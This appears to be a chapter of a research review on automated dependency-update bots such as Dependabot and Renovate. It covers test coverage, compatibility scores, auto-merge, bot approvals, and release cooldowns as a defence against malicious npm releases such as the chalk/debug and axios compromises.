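Others may assume that somebody in the package's own project has already read the change. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how much of the code in each update had been reviewed there. They found that 52.5% of updates were only partly reviewed, and that 9.0% of packages had full review for every update in the data. In 20.1% of updates, they could not trace at least one file to the package's source repository. A developer who compared the two releases in the repository would not see such a file.

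### The project's own tests

In a survey by He and colleagues, 85% of respondents said they respond fast to pull requests they can merge safely. Many seem to have meant requests that passed the tests. One respondent almost never had to look at Dependabot's requests "because I have tests", and six thought the bot works well only in projects with a good test suite.

Many requests have no test result. About 71% of the requests in He and colleagues' data had one. Only 38% had CI in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, which covers 579,206 Dependabot requests in 7,733 repositories from June 2017 to June 2021.

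A passing check can also give little or no information about the update. The researchers sorted the checks in these CI runs by name and classified 11% as useless, such as those that add a label to a pull request. Among requests that ran only useless checks, 94% passed, compared with 88% of those with at least one check that built the project.

Hejderup and Gousios (2021), in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, measured how well tests catch a bad update. They chose Java projects that displayed a badge for CI or test coverage, so these were probably better tested than most. They listed the functions that each project calls in its dependencies, ran the project's tests and recorded which of those functions the tests used:

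dependency coverage = dependency functions used during the tests / dependency functions the project calls anywhere

In half of the 521 projects, test coverage of direct dependencies was 58% or less. Including the dependencies' own dependencies lowered the median to 21%. An update could change any of the uncovered functions without causing a test to fail.

They then checked whether the tests detected faults in the dependency functions they did use. For 262 of the projects, they created 1.12 million artificial updates by planting small errors in those functions, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and ran the tests on each update. On average, a project's tests detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. The results varied widely, and in a quarter of the projects the tests detected at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies.

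These detection rates leave out the coverage gap, because the planted faults were all in functions that the tests already used. Average coverage of direct dependencies was 55%, so a fault in a randomly chosen function that the project calls would have a chance of detection of roughly:

0.55 × 0.47 ≈ 26%

The estimate is rough because it treats coverage and detection as unrelated, when projects with better coverage probably also catch more of the faults. The two averages also come from different sets of projects.

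A package's developers can catch crude errors before they publish, so artificial faults don't show how often real updates go wrong. Hejderup and Gousios therefore also reviewed 22 Dependabot requests by hand over two weeks in April 2020. They compared the source code of the old and new versions, traced how the project used the changed functions, and posted their assessment on the request so that maintainers could point out mistakes. They judged 15 updates safe and four unsafe. In the other three, the project didn't use the package. The projects' tests caught only one of the four unsafe updates.

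Maintainers confirmed one of the unsafe cases. A new version of commons-lang3, a widely used Java library, changed how it calculated the similarity between two pieces of text. The update would have broken the logic of a project that relied on the old result, but the project's tests still passed. Three misses out of four is not a reliable rate, because the sample is small and leaves out most of the requests the researchers came across, including updates to build plugins and testing tools.

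Each review took one to four hours, so a project with two requests a week, about the median in He and colleagues' sample, would need two to eight hours of review a week.

Hejderup and Gousios also tried Uppdatera, a tool they had built that checks, without running tests, whether the project's code can reach any changed functions. It flagged all four unsafe updates and correctly identified the three unused packages. But it also flagged seven of the 15 safe updates, often because the package's developers had rearranged code without changing what it did. A developer who relied on Uppdatera would have had to investigate 11 of the 22 updates.

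Developers sometimes merge an update that failed its automated checks. Mirhosseini and Parnin found that developers merged 2% of the Greenkeeper requests whose builds failed, and some users said they did so to test the update more thoroughly by hand. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* reports that developers merged 28% of the Dependabot requests that had failed CI. It attributes these merges to developers who knew that the failure was unrelated to the update. That is plausible, since many of Greenkeeper's reports were false alarms, but the researchers didn't ask the developers. The 28% also covers failures of any check, including code style checks, which a developer may reasonably ignore.

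### Other projects' test results

Dependabot's compatibility score is meant to help developers whose own tests are weak. It is the share of CI runs that passed, across projects, on pull requests that update the same package from the same old version to the same new one. A pull request counts only if the project's tests were passing beforehand, but it doesn't have to be merged. The badge shows "unknown" until there are at least five such pull requests, one of which may be the developer's own.

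Five results are too few to rule out a serious problem. If an update breaks one project in five, there is still about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five projects all pass and the badge shows 100%. Five passes out of five also score higher (100%) than 99 out of 100 (99%), although the second result is much stronger evidence. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* calculated a 90% confidence interval for each score with at least five results. For half of these scores, the interval extended more than 15 percentage points from the figure on the badge.

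Developers rarely see a compatibility score. He et al. found one on only 3.4% of pull requests. Scores were also rare for popular packages. Of the 1,629 version changes they looked up for 20 npm packages with over a million downloads a week, 98.5% had no score. This is partly because each score covers only one pair of old and new versions. If projects use ten different old versions of a package, their CI results for one new release are split among ten scores. Projects without CI contribute no results.

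*Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* reports a higher figure. In Dependabot's records, 17% of the 618,045 version changes had at least five CI results, but those records exclude version changes that no project had tested. Too few results may not be the only reason scores are missing, since He and colleagues found some missing even where many CI results existed. When they asked Dependabot's maintainers why, they were told that the information was confidential.

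The table shows how often developers merged version updates with different scores in He and colleagues' data.

| Compatibility score | Requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 485,501 | 70% |
| Below 80% | 1,321 | 30% |
| 80% to below 90% | 1,605 | 67% |
| 90% to below 95% | 1,794 | 73% |
| 95% to below 100% | 2,228 | 84% |
| 100% | 10,303 | 80% |

The correlation between an update's score and its merge rate is 0.37, which He and colleagues call weak. It doesn't show that developers relied on the score, because an update that fails in many projects will probably fail in the next one too, and the developer there could reject it based on their own test results without looking at the badge. Developers merged 70% of the requests that had no score, so a missing score doesn't seem to deter them. In the survey, 26% agreed that the scores are effective, 28% disagreed and 46% were neutral. One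 frequent Dependabot user hadn't known that the scores existed.

*Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* proposes combining results from similar old versions. For example, the score for an update to version 2.0.4 could include updates from any 2.0.x version. This would raise the share of version changes with at least five results from 17% to 39%, and including every 2.x version would raise it to 68%. But an update that works from 2.3.0 may still fail from 2.1.0. The paper also recommends showing a confidence interval beside the score and giving more weight to projects that test the updated package thoroughly.

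Another proposal is to personalise the score using the project's own history. To test this, the researchers built models to predict whether a developer would merge a request. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen merged request above a randomly chosen unmerged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model using only the compatibility score had an AUC of 0.62. One using how many earlier requests had passed CI and how many the developers had merged reached 0.76.

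A personalised score based on past merges can predict what developers will do without being good advice. If a project merges every update, its score could be high even for a harmful one. The result fits Mohayeji and colleagues' finding that many projects merged either all of their security updates or none. Some developers seem to decide once whether to trust the bot and then treat all its requests alike.

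Renovate has its own badges, called Merge Confidence. He et al. wrote in March 2023 that the badges give more information than Dependabot's score, but that it was unclear whether Renovate's features worked in practice. To find out, researchers would have to follow merged updates and count how many broke something at each confidence level, because merge rates would show only whether developers believed the badges.

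### Release notes and version numbers

In He and colleagues' data, 24.8% of Dependabot's pull requests lacked release notes. Eight survey respondents wanted a bot that always shows release notes. One complained that package maintainers "very often don't bother to write meaningful release notes".

Greenkeeper users told Mirhosseini and Parnin that they wanted different amounts of detail. Some asked for changelog entries instead of lists of commit messages, so they could judge the scope of a change. Another found the pull requests "too busy" and wanted only the package name, version and CI result. This user was also open to a score that estimated the risk of merging.

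Even careful release notes cover only the changes that the package's developers noticed and thought worth mentioning. Those developers also can't know how every project uses their package, so they may describe a corrected calculation as a bug fix even though it breaks a project that relied on the old result.

Every update has a version number, which developers can read quickly. Hejderup and Gousios reviewed 22 updates, which provide a small test of the semantic versioning convention.

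| Type of update | Safe | Package not used | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Minor | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Major | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The riskier updates were mostly the ones the convention would predict, but two of the eight minor updates were unsafe, and under the convention none should have been. The count may be three of nine, because the paper's results table lists the confirmed commons-lang3 case as a major update while its text calls it minor. The sample is too small to estimate how often minor releases break code.

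Larger studies found that packages often change in ways that could break programs that use them. Ruiz and colleagues, whose work Mirhosseini and Parnin describe, tested 68 versions of 15 popular Java libraries and found such behaviour changes in 52 of the versions. Dietrich and colleagues, cited by Hejderup and Gousios, found breaking changes in 75% of the Java library updates they simulated, but only a few of those updates caused an error. A project usually uses only part of a package, so its developers can often merge a breaking release without noticing a problem.

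### Failed builds and reversed updates

Developers who have had a bad update may distrust later ones. Mirhosseini and Parnin called this upgrade suspicion, and later papers call it update suspicion. One developer, who had updated a large .NET library for its bug fixes and got "a couple of nasty regression bugs" instead, asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?"

Mohayeji and colleagues found similar worries in the reasons developers gave for how they handled vulnerabilities. Developers cited compatibility in 59 of the 213 cases they explained, and in 40 of those they said the update would introduce breaking changes. Most Dependabot users seem less worried. In He and colleagues' survey, 74% agreed that Dependabot's pull requests do not take much work to review and merge.

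Mirhosseini and Parnin thought the suspicion was justified because 24% of Greenkeeper's builds failed, but some of those failures were probably false alarms. The data behind Dependabot's compatibility scores include only projects whose tests passed before the update, which removes some false alarms. In those data, about 12% of the pull requests with a build check failed, half the Greenkeeper rate, although the two figures come from different bots and projects.

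In Mirhosseini and Parnin's data, projects with Greenkeeper returned to an older version 35% more often than projects with neither a bot nor a badge, but they also made about 58% more upgrades. Part of the increase in reversals therefore came from developers updating more often, and there is no sign that they chose worse updates.

The researchers counted downgrades from every change to a project's manifest, not just changes that undid a Greenkeeper pull request. They also counted a narrower version range as a downgrade, so changing 1.x to 1.0.x to avoid future surprises would count even if the installed version stayed the same.

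Mohayeji and colleagues looked for reversals among about 2,400 Dependabot security updates that developers had merged, and found none. If each update had the same independent chance of being reversed, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 800, at 95% confidence. The researchers observed projects for only a year, so they had little time to catch reversals of updates merged near the end.

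Both results can be true because the two bots proposed different kinds of update. Greenkeeper proposed every new release, including those that the package's developers corrected minutes later, while Dependabot's security updates propose the lowest safe version. About 94% of the vulnerabilities that Dependabot's commits fixed needed only a patch or minor update.

Developers had also filtered the security updates before merging them, refusing or ignoring 43%. Some of those were probably among the most likely to break something. Manual fixes had a slightly higher share of major version changes, which fits this explanation.

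Reverting a security update also brings back a known vulnerability, which reverting an ordinary update usually doesn't. A developer whose project breaks after a security update therefore has good reason to keep the new version and fix the project's own code. Mohayeji and colleagues searched for reverted updates, so they would not have counted such fixes. Their result shows that developers kept the updates they merged, but those updates may still have caused extra work.

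Neither study could count faults that nobody noticed. An update that changes a calculation can pass the tests and cause a wrong result months later, and a malicious release may cause no visible failure. Developers have no reason to reverse an update if they never connect it with the problem.

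## When are updates merged without a human decision?

Developers who merge every update that passes the tests can use auto-merge, which merges a pull request without a human decision once it meets the project's conditions. These usually include a passing CI run. Renovate has auto-merge built in, but Dependabot users have to write their own workflow or install a separate app.

### From update type to merge

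Suppose Vera wants patch updates to merge without her. GitHub documents a workflow for this, a series of steps that runs each time someone opens a pull request:

1. The workflow checks that Dependabot opened the request and skips it if anyone else did.
2. An add-on reads the dependency's name, whether the finished product uses it or only its developers do, and whether the update is a patch, minor or major one.
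3. If the update matches Vera's rule, the workflow turns on GitHub's auto-merge for that request.
4. GitHub merges the request once it has passed every check and received every approval that the project requires.

An update from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 would be merged without Vera seeing it, while an update to 3.0.0 would wait for her. If a required test failed, the pull request would stay open.

The last step depends on a separate setting, because GitHub waits only for checks the project has marked as required. If Vera hasn't marked any, a pull request can merge before her tests finish or after they fail. The workflow for the Ruby programming language has its own waiting step, which looks for test results every 30 seconds.

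Some auto-merge rules cover many more updates than others. GitHub's example merges only patch updates to one named package. The rule in Nais' *Dependabot with auto-merge*, a guide for users of an application platform, merges all updates to GitHub Actions and all except major updates to other dependencies.

All these rules take the update type from the version number, so they depend on the package's developers having chosen that number correctly. Of the 22 updates that Hejderup and Gousios reviewed, ten were patches and none of those was unsafe, which gives some support to a patch-only rule. But with only ten patch updates, the true share of unsafe patches could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

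### Merging without a pull request

Renovate users turn on auto-merge in the configuration file, either for all updates or for certain packages and update types. In their guide, Renovate's maintainers recommend it for updates a developer would merge anyway, and advise against it when the developer wants to read the changelog or code first. They consider code-checking tools good candidates because the check itself will fail if a new version requires changes to the project's code. Their sample rule for auto-merging patch and minor updates excludes packages below version 1.0.0, which may introduce breaking changes at any time under semantic versioning.

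The maintainers also suggest that refreshing the lockfile is probably the safest change to merge automatically, because it doesn't change the manifest. This is debatable, since a refresh updates every package to the newest version the manifest's ranges allow, and one merge can bring in dozens of new releases.

Even with auto-merge, developers may get one notification when a pull request opens and another when it merges. Renovate can avoid both by testing the update on a separate branch without opening a pull request. It then merges the update directly into the main branch if the tests pass, or opens a pull request for a person to review if they fail.

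This setting makes merge rates misleading. Suppose 88 of 100 updates pass and merge without a pull request, and the other 12 become pull requests. If developers repair and merge six of those, the project has adopted 94 of the 100 updates, but the merge rate for its pull requests is 50%.

Auto-merge also handles conflicts between updates that change the same lockfile. Renovate merges the first update, rebases the second, waits for its tests and then merges it. Renovate merges only one update into each branch per run, so a long queue clears slowly, but no developer has to monitor it.

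### Approvals from other bots

Many projects require someone other than a request's author to approve it. In these projects, Renovate can't merge its own requests unless the developers exempt it from the rule or something else approves them. Mend offers helper apps that approve every request Renovate is set to merge. GitHub's documentation includes a workflow that approves all of Dependabot's requests. A team at the University of Cambridge found that approval was the only check on Renovate's requests that still needed a human, so it had a second bot act as "a basic reviewer".

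A request in one of these projects can therefore have a recorded approval even though no person looked at it. In other cases, a person decides to merge a request and a bot carries out the merge. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of pull requests from AI coding agents, found 54 requests that a bot account had merged or approved. A person had completed a review of 33 of them before the bot merged them, and the other 21 had no recorded review. Researchers who look only at which account merged a request can easily misjudge who made the decision.

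### GitHub's objection

The older Dependabot Preview had an auto-merge feature that was off by default and required CI. According to Alfadel and colleagues, projects could limit it to security updates. In *Automatic Dependabot merges*, Arko (2022) remembers it as an "amazing, glorious, wonderful feature" that took one click on a checkbox.

GitHub left out auto-merge when it built Dependabot into the site. A reply to a user, reproduced in *No Auto Merge* (2021), cites concern about auto-merge "being used to quickly propagate a malicious package across the ecosystem". That April, GitHub's *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!* (2021) gave a broader reason, that developers should always verify their dependencies before merging them.

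The same post recommended third-party apps or GitHub Actions to developers who had already vetted their dependencies or used only internal ones. The exception for internal packages makes sense, but the one for vetted packages is weaker because bots propose new releases, and a developer who checked version 2.3.4 last year hasn't checked the code in 2.3.5.

Arko spent several days building a replacement, copying instructions from blog posts and fixing errors in the configuration file. According to He et al., a GitHub change to workflows triggered by Dependabot's pull requests could stop such replacements from working on public repositories, and this finally led several projects to drop the bot.

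GitHub now publishes a workflow that developers can copy to merge Dependabot's pull requests automatically. In January 2026, it also retired several Dependabot comment commands, including "@dependabot merge", and told users to merge with the site's ordinary features instead (GitHub, 2026). Dependabot itself still has no auto-merge setting. A malicious package would spread just as fast through a workflow as through a built-in setting, so leaving the setting out helps only to the extent that the extra work deters developers from automating merges.

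### How common auto-merge is

He and colleagues found that third-party auto-merge tools had merged 8.17% "of pull requests" in their data, which run to February 2022. They don't specify whether this is a share of all Dependabot requests or only of the merged ones. Tanaka and colleagues read it as a share of all requests, which would mean the tools merged about 44,000 of the 540,665 requests, or roughly 12% of those that were merged. If it is a share of only the merged requests, the tools did 8% of the merging, so people merged most of the updates in either case.

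Tanaka and colleagues found that about 14% of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot turned on GitHub's own auto-merge for at least one Dependabot pull request between July 2025 and April 2026. This figure is a share of projects rather than of pull requests, so it doesn't show whether auto-merge has become more common since 2022.

The researchers call their figure a lower bound on automated merging because it leaves out projects that merge only through other tools. But it also includes some human decisions, since a developer can look at a request, decide to accept it, and turn on auto-merge to avoid waiting for the tests. The share of projects that merge updates with no human decision could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

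Some developers let an automerge rule handle almost every update. One respondent to He and colleagues' survey said that 99.99% of their project's Dependabot pull requests were merged automatically.

### Speed and breakage

In Alfadel and colleagues' model of which merged security updates had merged within four days, auto-merge was the second-best predictor, after the share of earlier updates that the project had accepted. Its coefficient was 1.32 (p < 0.001), which multiplies the odds of a fast merge by:

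e^1.32 ≈ 3.7

If 77% of a project's merges would be fast without auto-merge, odds 3.7 times as high would correspond to about 93%. This is only an association, since projects that turn on auto-merge may also have better tests or more attentive developers. Part of the association is also nearly true by definition, because a rule that merges a request as soon as CI passes will rarely take four days. The model covers only merged requests, so it doesn't measure whether auto-merge gets more updates adopted.

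Alfadel and colleagues recommend auto-merge for security updates, particularly in projects that are inactive or short of resources. Their reasons are that half of the unmerged requests had been superseded and that tests rarely failed. The second reason is weak, because their 3.2% figure probably understates test failures. Auto-merge also has a drawback in inactive projects, where there may be nobody to notice that an update has broken something.

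None of the studies discussed here compares how often updates break projects with and without auto-merge. Counting reverted updates would not be enough, because developers who merge by hand may notice faults sooner, and projects with auto-merge may have fewer faults to begin with. Researchers could run a fairer test by automatically merging a random half of the requests that pass CI in the same project and leaving the rest to a person. They could then count how many updates in each half caused a fault, including the updates the person refused.

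### What a human click adds

In He and colleagues' survey, 19 of the 84 respondents whose wishes the researchers could classify asked for auto-merge. One said it might be somewhat dangerous but "basically already happens when I merge such PRs". Another wanted to hear about Dependabot's pull requests only when the tests failed.

Automatically merging updates that pass their tests could leave developers with far fewer requests to handle. If a project gets two requests a week and 12% of them fail, which is the failure rate in the data behind Dependabot's compatibility scores, the developer would handle about one request a month instead of eight or nine.

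Automatic merging is worthwhile only if a project's tests are good, and tests often miss faults in dependencies. *Automatically merging dependabot PRs*, a developer's account, reports that auto-merging works particularly well in projects where code checks and tests can block a merge. He et al. likewise recommend it for projects with thorough tests that their developers trust to detect incompatible updates.

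Better tests do less to address GitHub's concern about malicious packages, because a harmful release can behave normally while the tests run. He et al. argue that individual developers lack the time and expertise to check releases for malicious code, and that registries such as npm should do it. A survey respondent who merges about 60 updates a day likewise couldn't tell whether hackers had published any of them, and wanted an authority where people check each release.

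Checking a release once at the registry would take less work than checking it in every project that uses it, but the registry would have far more releases to examine than people can read. Its checks also couldn't show whether an otherwise harmless change would break a particular project. Developers deciding today whether to turn on auto-merge have to rely on the checks registries already make.

Human approval works as a check on updates only if people sometimes refuse ones that have passed the tests. Opponents of auto-merge see this approval as the last check before new code enters a project, but Alfadel and colleagues' list of reasons for closing pull requests has no category for updates that a developer rejected after reading the new code. Some refusals could be counted among the superseded requests.

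Few developers seem to read enough of the code for their approval to be a strong check. In Hamer and colleagues' survey of Rust contributors, 24% said they always or often review a package's changes. If those developers caught every problem and the others caught none, approval would stop about a quarter of the bad updates that pass the tests.

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, and bots opened 154 pull requests to adopt them, according to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. Of the 95 that were merged, bot accounts merged 50 without any user interaction, so people probably merged most of the other 45.

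Despite these figures, people may still do better than an automatic rule. The other 59 requests never merged, some perhaps because a person refused them or hadn't yet got to them. The count also probably overstates how much merging is automatic in normal times. Developers stop accepting a release once they know it is malicious, so the fastest merges make up an unusually large share. One project, generator-jhipster, merged the update automatically 16 minutes after the request opened.

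When someone merges an update by hand, even without reading it, a person is present who may notice if something breaks. Developers in *RFC*, a GitHub discussion about auto-merge, suggested keeping this benefit by auto-merging only when colleagues are working. One proposed merging only between 11:00 and 16:00 from Monday to Thursday, excluding holidays. Another suggested waiting for a sign that people were at work, such as a "good morning" thread in the team chat.

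Requiring a developer to merge updates manually also delays them, which gives other people time to discover that a release is malicious or broken. If the developer merges everything unread every Friday afternoon, the delay is up to a week. A rule that makes the bot wait a set number of days before proposing an update can provide the same delay without the developer.

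## Does waiting before updating keep out malicious releases?

Waiting a few days before updating, which developers call a cooldown, would have kept out most of the malicious releases that made headlines in recent years, because registries usually removed them within hours. A cooldown gives little protection against malicious code that stays hidden for weeks, and attackers may learn to outlast it.

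### How bots spread a malicious release

An attacker who takes over a package developer's account can publish a new version of a package that thousands of projects use. Registries such as npm make that version available within seconds. At its next check, Dependabot or Renovate finds the higher version number and opens a pull request, as it would for a genuine release.

A malicious release can do harm even if nobody merges the pull request. An npm package can run a script during installation, and a new pull request normally starts the project's CI, which installs the package to test it. A malicious script can then search the CI machine for passwords and access keys before any developer has seen the request.

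### The chalk and debug attack

On 8 September 2025, attackers took over the npm account of Josh Junon, who helps maintain two small JavaScript packages, chalk and debug. According to Krebs on Security (2025), they emailed Junon a request to update the account's two-factor authentication, with a link to a copy of npm's login page that captured the login details and one-time code. The attackers changed the account's email address, which locked Junon out for a time, and added malicious code to at least 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week.

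According to the debug project's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-4x49-vf9v-38px* (2025), version 4.4.2 was functionally identical to the previous version apart from the added malware. In a web browser, the malware tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments to the attackers. Tests in projects that use debug would probably have passed, since the package's normal functions still worked. The version number also marked the release as a patch, so even an auto-merge rule limited to patches could have accepted it.

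Aikido, a security company that scans new releases for malicious code, found the attack and alerted Junon on Bluesky. fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* says the attack began around 13:00 UTC, and Junon confirmed the takeover at 15:15. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says the malicious versions were live for roughly two hours. Some may have stayed up longer, because the advisory says npm removed the debug release "over the course of the day". Copies could also survive in companies' private registries, so five days later the package's owner published a clean, higher-numbered version to replace them.

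### The axios attack

The attack on axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, took more preparation. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the account of Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer. About two weeks before the attack, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles. They then held a video meeting, where a message said that something on Saayman's computer was out of date. Saayman installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers remote control of the computer and access to the npm account.

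| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March 2026, 05:57 | A new package called plain-crypto-js appears on npm |
| 31 March, 00:21 | The attackers publish axios 1.14.1, which installs a malicious version of plain-crypto-js |
| About 01:00 | They publish axios 0.30.4 with the same malware, and outsiders first detect the attack |
| About 01:00 | Users report the problem on GitHub, and the attackers delete the reports from Saayman's account |
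| 01:38 | Another axios developer proposes marking the versions as deprecated and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | The malicious axios versions disappear from npm |

Version 1.14.1 was live for two hours and 54 minutes. People detected it after about 40 minutes, and getting it removed took the rest of that time. By then, the bots had opened the 154 pull requests that GitGuardian counted.

OpenAI was among the companies affected. Its *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated workflow for signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies an app as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not obtain the certificate, but replaced it anyway and told Mac users to update their apps. It blamed the workflow's settings, including the lack of a minimum age for new packages.

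### From unpublished packages to malware

Cooldowns were first meant to protect projects from withdrawn releases rather than malicious ones. Tanaka and colleagues explain that Renovate introduced a setting called stabilityDays in 2019 because npm let developers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, so a project that updated immediately could find that its new version no longer existed. The setting, now called minimumReleaseAge, marks an update as pending until the version is old enough. In the same year, another bot, Depfu, began offering delays of a few days to a month, mainly to send fewer pull requests.

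In 2025, security became the main reason for waiting. Dependabot added an optional cooldown in July, with a general delay and separate delays for major, minor and patch releases. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists similar settings that five JavaScript package managers added within six months. It also reports that Renovate's recommended settings now include a three-day wait for npm packages, and that the security company Snyk delays its automatic upgrade requests by 21 days, which users can't change.

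On 14 July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's version updates. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), the default applies to every supported package ecosystem on github.com, and projects can choose another period or opt out. Security updates still arrive immediately. For these updates, Dependabot also overrides any waiting period set in the package managers pnpm and Yarn, which could otherwise block the fix.

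### How much exposure three days removes

Suppose many projects use the same package, their bots check for updates once every 24 hours, and the checks are spread evenly through the day. If a malicious version is live for two hours, the share of projects whose bots find it is:

2 / 24 ≈ 8%

With a three-day cooldown, the bot ignores any version less than 72 hours old. The malicious version has been gone for 70 hours by then, so no project receives a request for it. In general, the share of projects that receive a request is:

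(time the version is live − cooldown) / time between checks

A negative result means 0%, and a result above one means 100%. The table applies the formula to daily and weekly checks.

| Malicious version is live for | Daily checks, no cooldown | Daily checks, three-day cooldown | Weekly checks, no cooldown | Weekly checks, three-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 hours 54 minutes (axios 1.14.1) | 12% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
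| 4 days | 100% | 100% | 57% | 14% |
| 5 weeks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An 8% risk per attack adds up over time. If attackers compromise ten of a project's dependencies over the years, each for two hours, there is about a 58% chance, or 1 − (11/12)¹⁰, that the bot proposes at least one malicious version.

Checking less often also lowers the risk from short attacks, but less reliably, because a check can still fall within the two hours. Real checks also aren't spread evenly through the day. The malicious axios version was live from 00:21 to 03:15 UTC, which is night-time in Europe, so European projects that run Renovate only at night probably faced a much higher risk than 12%.

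### Which projects chose to wait

Few projects turned on Dependabot's cooldown while it was optional. By the end of April 2026, 135 (9%) of the 1,462 repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied had adopted it. Adoption grew most in March and April, which could partly be a response to the axios attack at the end of March.

Two researchers independently read the commit messages, pull requests and linked discussions to find out why each project had adopted the cooldown. Security was at least part of the motive in 83 of the 92 cases where they could identify one. Six projects wanted only to reduce the noise or work of update requests, and three had copied a shared configuration. Even if none of the 43 unexplained adoptions had to do with security, security would still have been a motive in 61% of all adoptions.

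Of the 75 cooldown adoptions motivated purely by security, 43 were responses to a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for known problems. One such linter, zizmor, examines GitHub workflows and warns about a Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days. That may help explain why seven days was the most common choice, used in 64.3% of the 244 cases where a project had set a general delay for a package ecosystem. A project that sets GitHub's newer default of three days would still get zizmor's warning.

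Projects that merge updates automatically have the most to gain from a cooldown, since no person may look at the release first. But they were not clearly more likely to adopt one. Among projects that adopted a cooldown, 20% used auto-merge, compared with 13.4% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those percentages imply that about 178 of the roughly 205 projects using GitHub's auto-merge had never set a Dependabot cooldown. Some may have set a delay in their package manager instead, which the study did not count.

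No project permanently removed its cooldown. Three Homebrew repositories removed it while investigating why Dependabot had stopped opening requests, and later restored it. Six changes lengthened a general delay from three or four days to seven, and none shortened one. One project's cooldown had no effect because its configuration said "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4". The researchers excluded this project from the 1,462. A built-in default avoids this mistake.

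### Three days or seven

The case for waiting three days rests mainly on how quickly people caught past attacks. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. It names axios, ua-parser-js, Solana web3.js and Ledger Connect Kit as packages whose malicious versions disappeared within hours. GitHub doesn't say how many of the 21 lasted longer than three days.

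William Woodruff, a programmer whose November 2025 post helped to popularise cooldowns, examined ten attacks. In eight of them, attackers had less than a week to reach users. A 14-day wait would have stopped all but one of the ten, according to the passages quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025). Ten attacks are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks lasting less than a week would run from 44% to 97%.

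However, both lists include only attacks that people discovered and wrote about, and popular packages attract more scrutiny. The typical attack may therefore last longer than these examples suggest.

GitHub also reports that it published more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in its database in the year to May 2026. This figure is less useful for judging the value of a bot's cooldown, because GitHub describes the total as newly catalogued malicious packages, while a dependency bot proposes new versions only of packages that a project already uses.

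An even shorter wait would have stopped some of the best-known attacks. Datadog, a monitoring company, calculates in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) that waiting 12 hours would have blocked both the axios attack and s1ngularity, an attack on npm packages in which the malicious versions were live for about four hours. Datadog considers 12 hours a bare minimum and suggests a week. The extra days protect against attacks that take longer to discover, but they also delay every genuine release. Tanaka and colleagues note that their data don't establish either three or seven days as the best choice.

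### Installations that bypass the bot

Dependabot's cooldown delays only the pull requests that Dependabot opens. A developer who installs a package by hand can still get a version published ten minutes ago. An automated build that accepts a range of versions and has no lockfile can too. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

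After the axios attack, OpenAI began adding minimum release ages to its package managers' settings. In May 2026, a malicious release of TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages, still reached two employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), neither computer had received the new settings, which would have prevented the download. The attackers obtained a limited number of credentials from source code repositories that the two employees could access.

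Some attacks bypass a cooldown because they don't involve a new version. Many projects refer to a GitHub Action by a tag, a label that its owner can move to different code. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, attackers rewrote the tags of a widely used action, codfish/semantic-release-action, in June 2026. A project that relies on such a tag can receive the new code the next time its workflow runs, without a pull request from a bot.

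Even when a bot proposes an update to an action, it may calculate the update's age from the wrong date. *package managers need to cool down* reports that Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind the tag, not the date of the release. If a developer wrote the code 100 days ago but released it yesterday, the update passes a seven-day cooldown immediately.

### Fixes that arrive later

The most obvious drawback of a cooldown is that it delays good releases along with bad ones. With evenly spaced daily checks, a new version used to wait half a day on average before Dependabot proposed it, and now waits about three and a half days. The delay hardly matters for a routine feature, and it helps when a package's developers publish several corrections in a row, because the project can skip the first attempts.

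Cooldowns can also delay security fixes. Willison (2025), who supports cooldowns, acknowledges that each hour of delay gives attackers another hour to exploit a vulnerability that the update would fix. Dependabot exempts security updates from the cooldown, but the fixed release often comes out before the public advisory. Until the advisory is published, Dependabot treats the fix as an ordinary update and delays it.

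The wait is short compared with existing delays. For the projects with version updates in Hasan and colleagues' Java data, three extra days would lengthen the median delay by under a third and make little difference to the slowest fixes. The trade-off is less favourable for a project that merges everything within hours, or that depends on a package where attackers exploit new flaws quickly. Some projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study exempted cryptographic libraries for this reason.

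The exemption could also let attackers bypass the cooldown. insanitybit suggests that an attacker could publish a malicious release and then register a vulnerability in the previous version, so that projects hurry to update. For this to work against Dependabot, GitHub would have to publish an advisory naming the malicious release as the fix. That would draw security reviewers' attention to the release, so the trick seems possible but risky for the attacker.

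### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. In this view, developers without a cooldown are "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". They install the malicious release and suffer the damage, and the registry removes the release before everyone else updates. If all projects waited three days, the first victims would install it on the fourth day instead.

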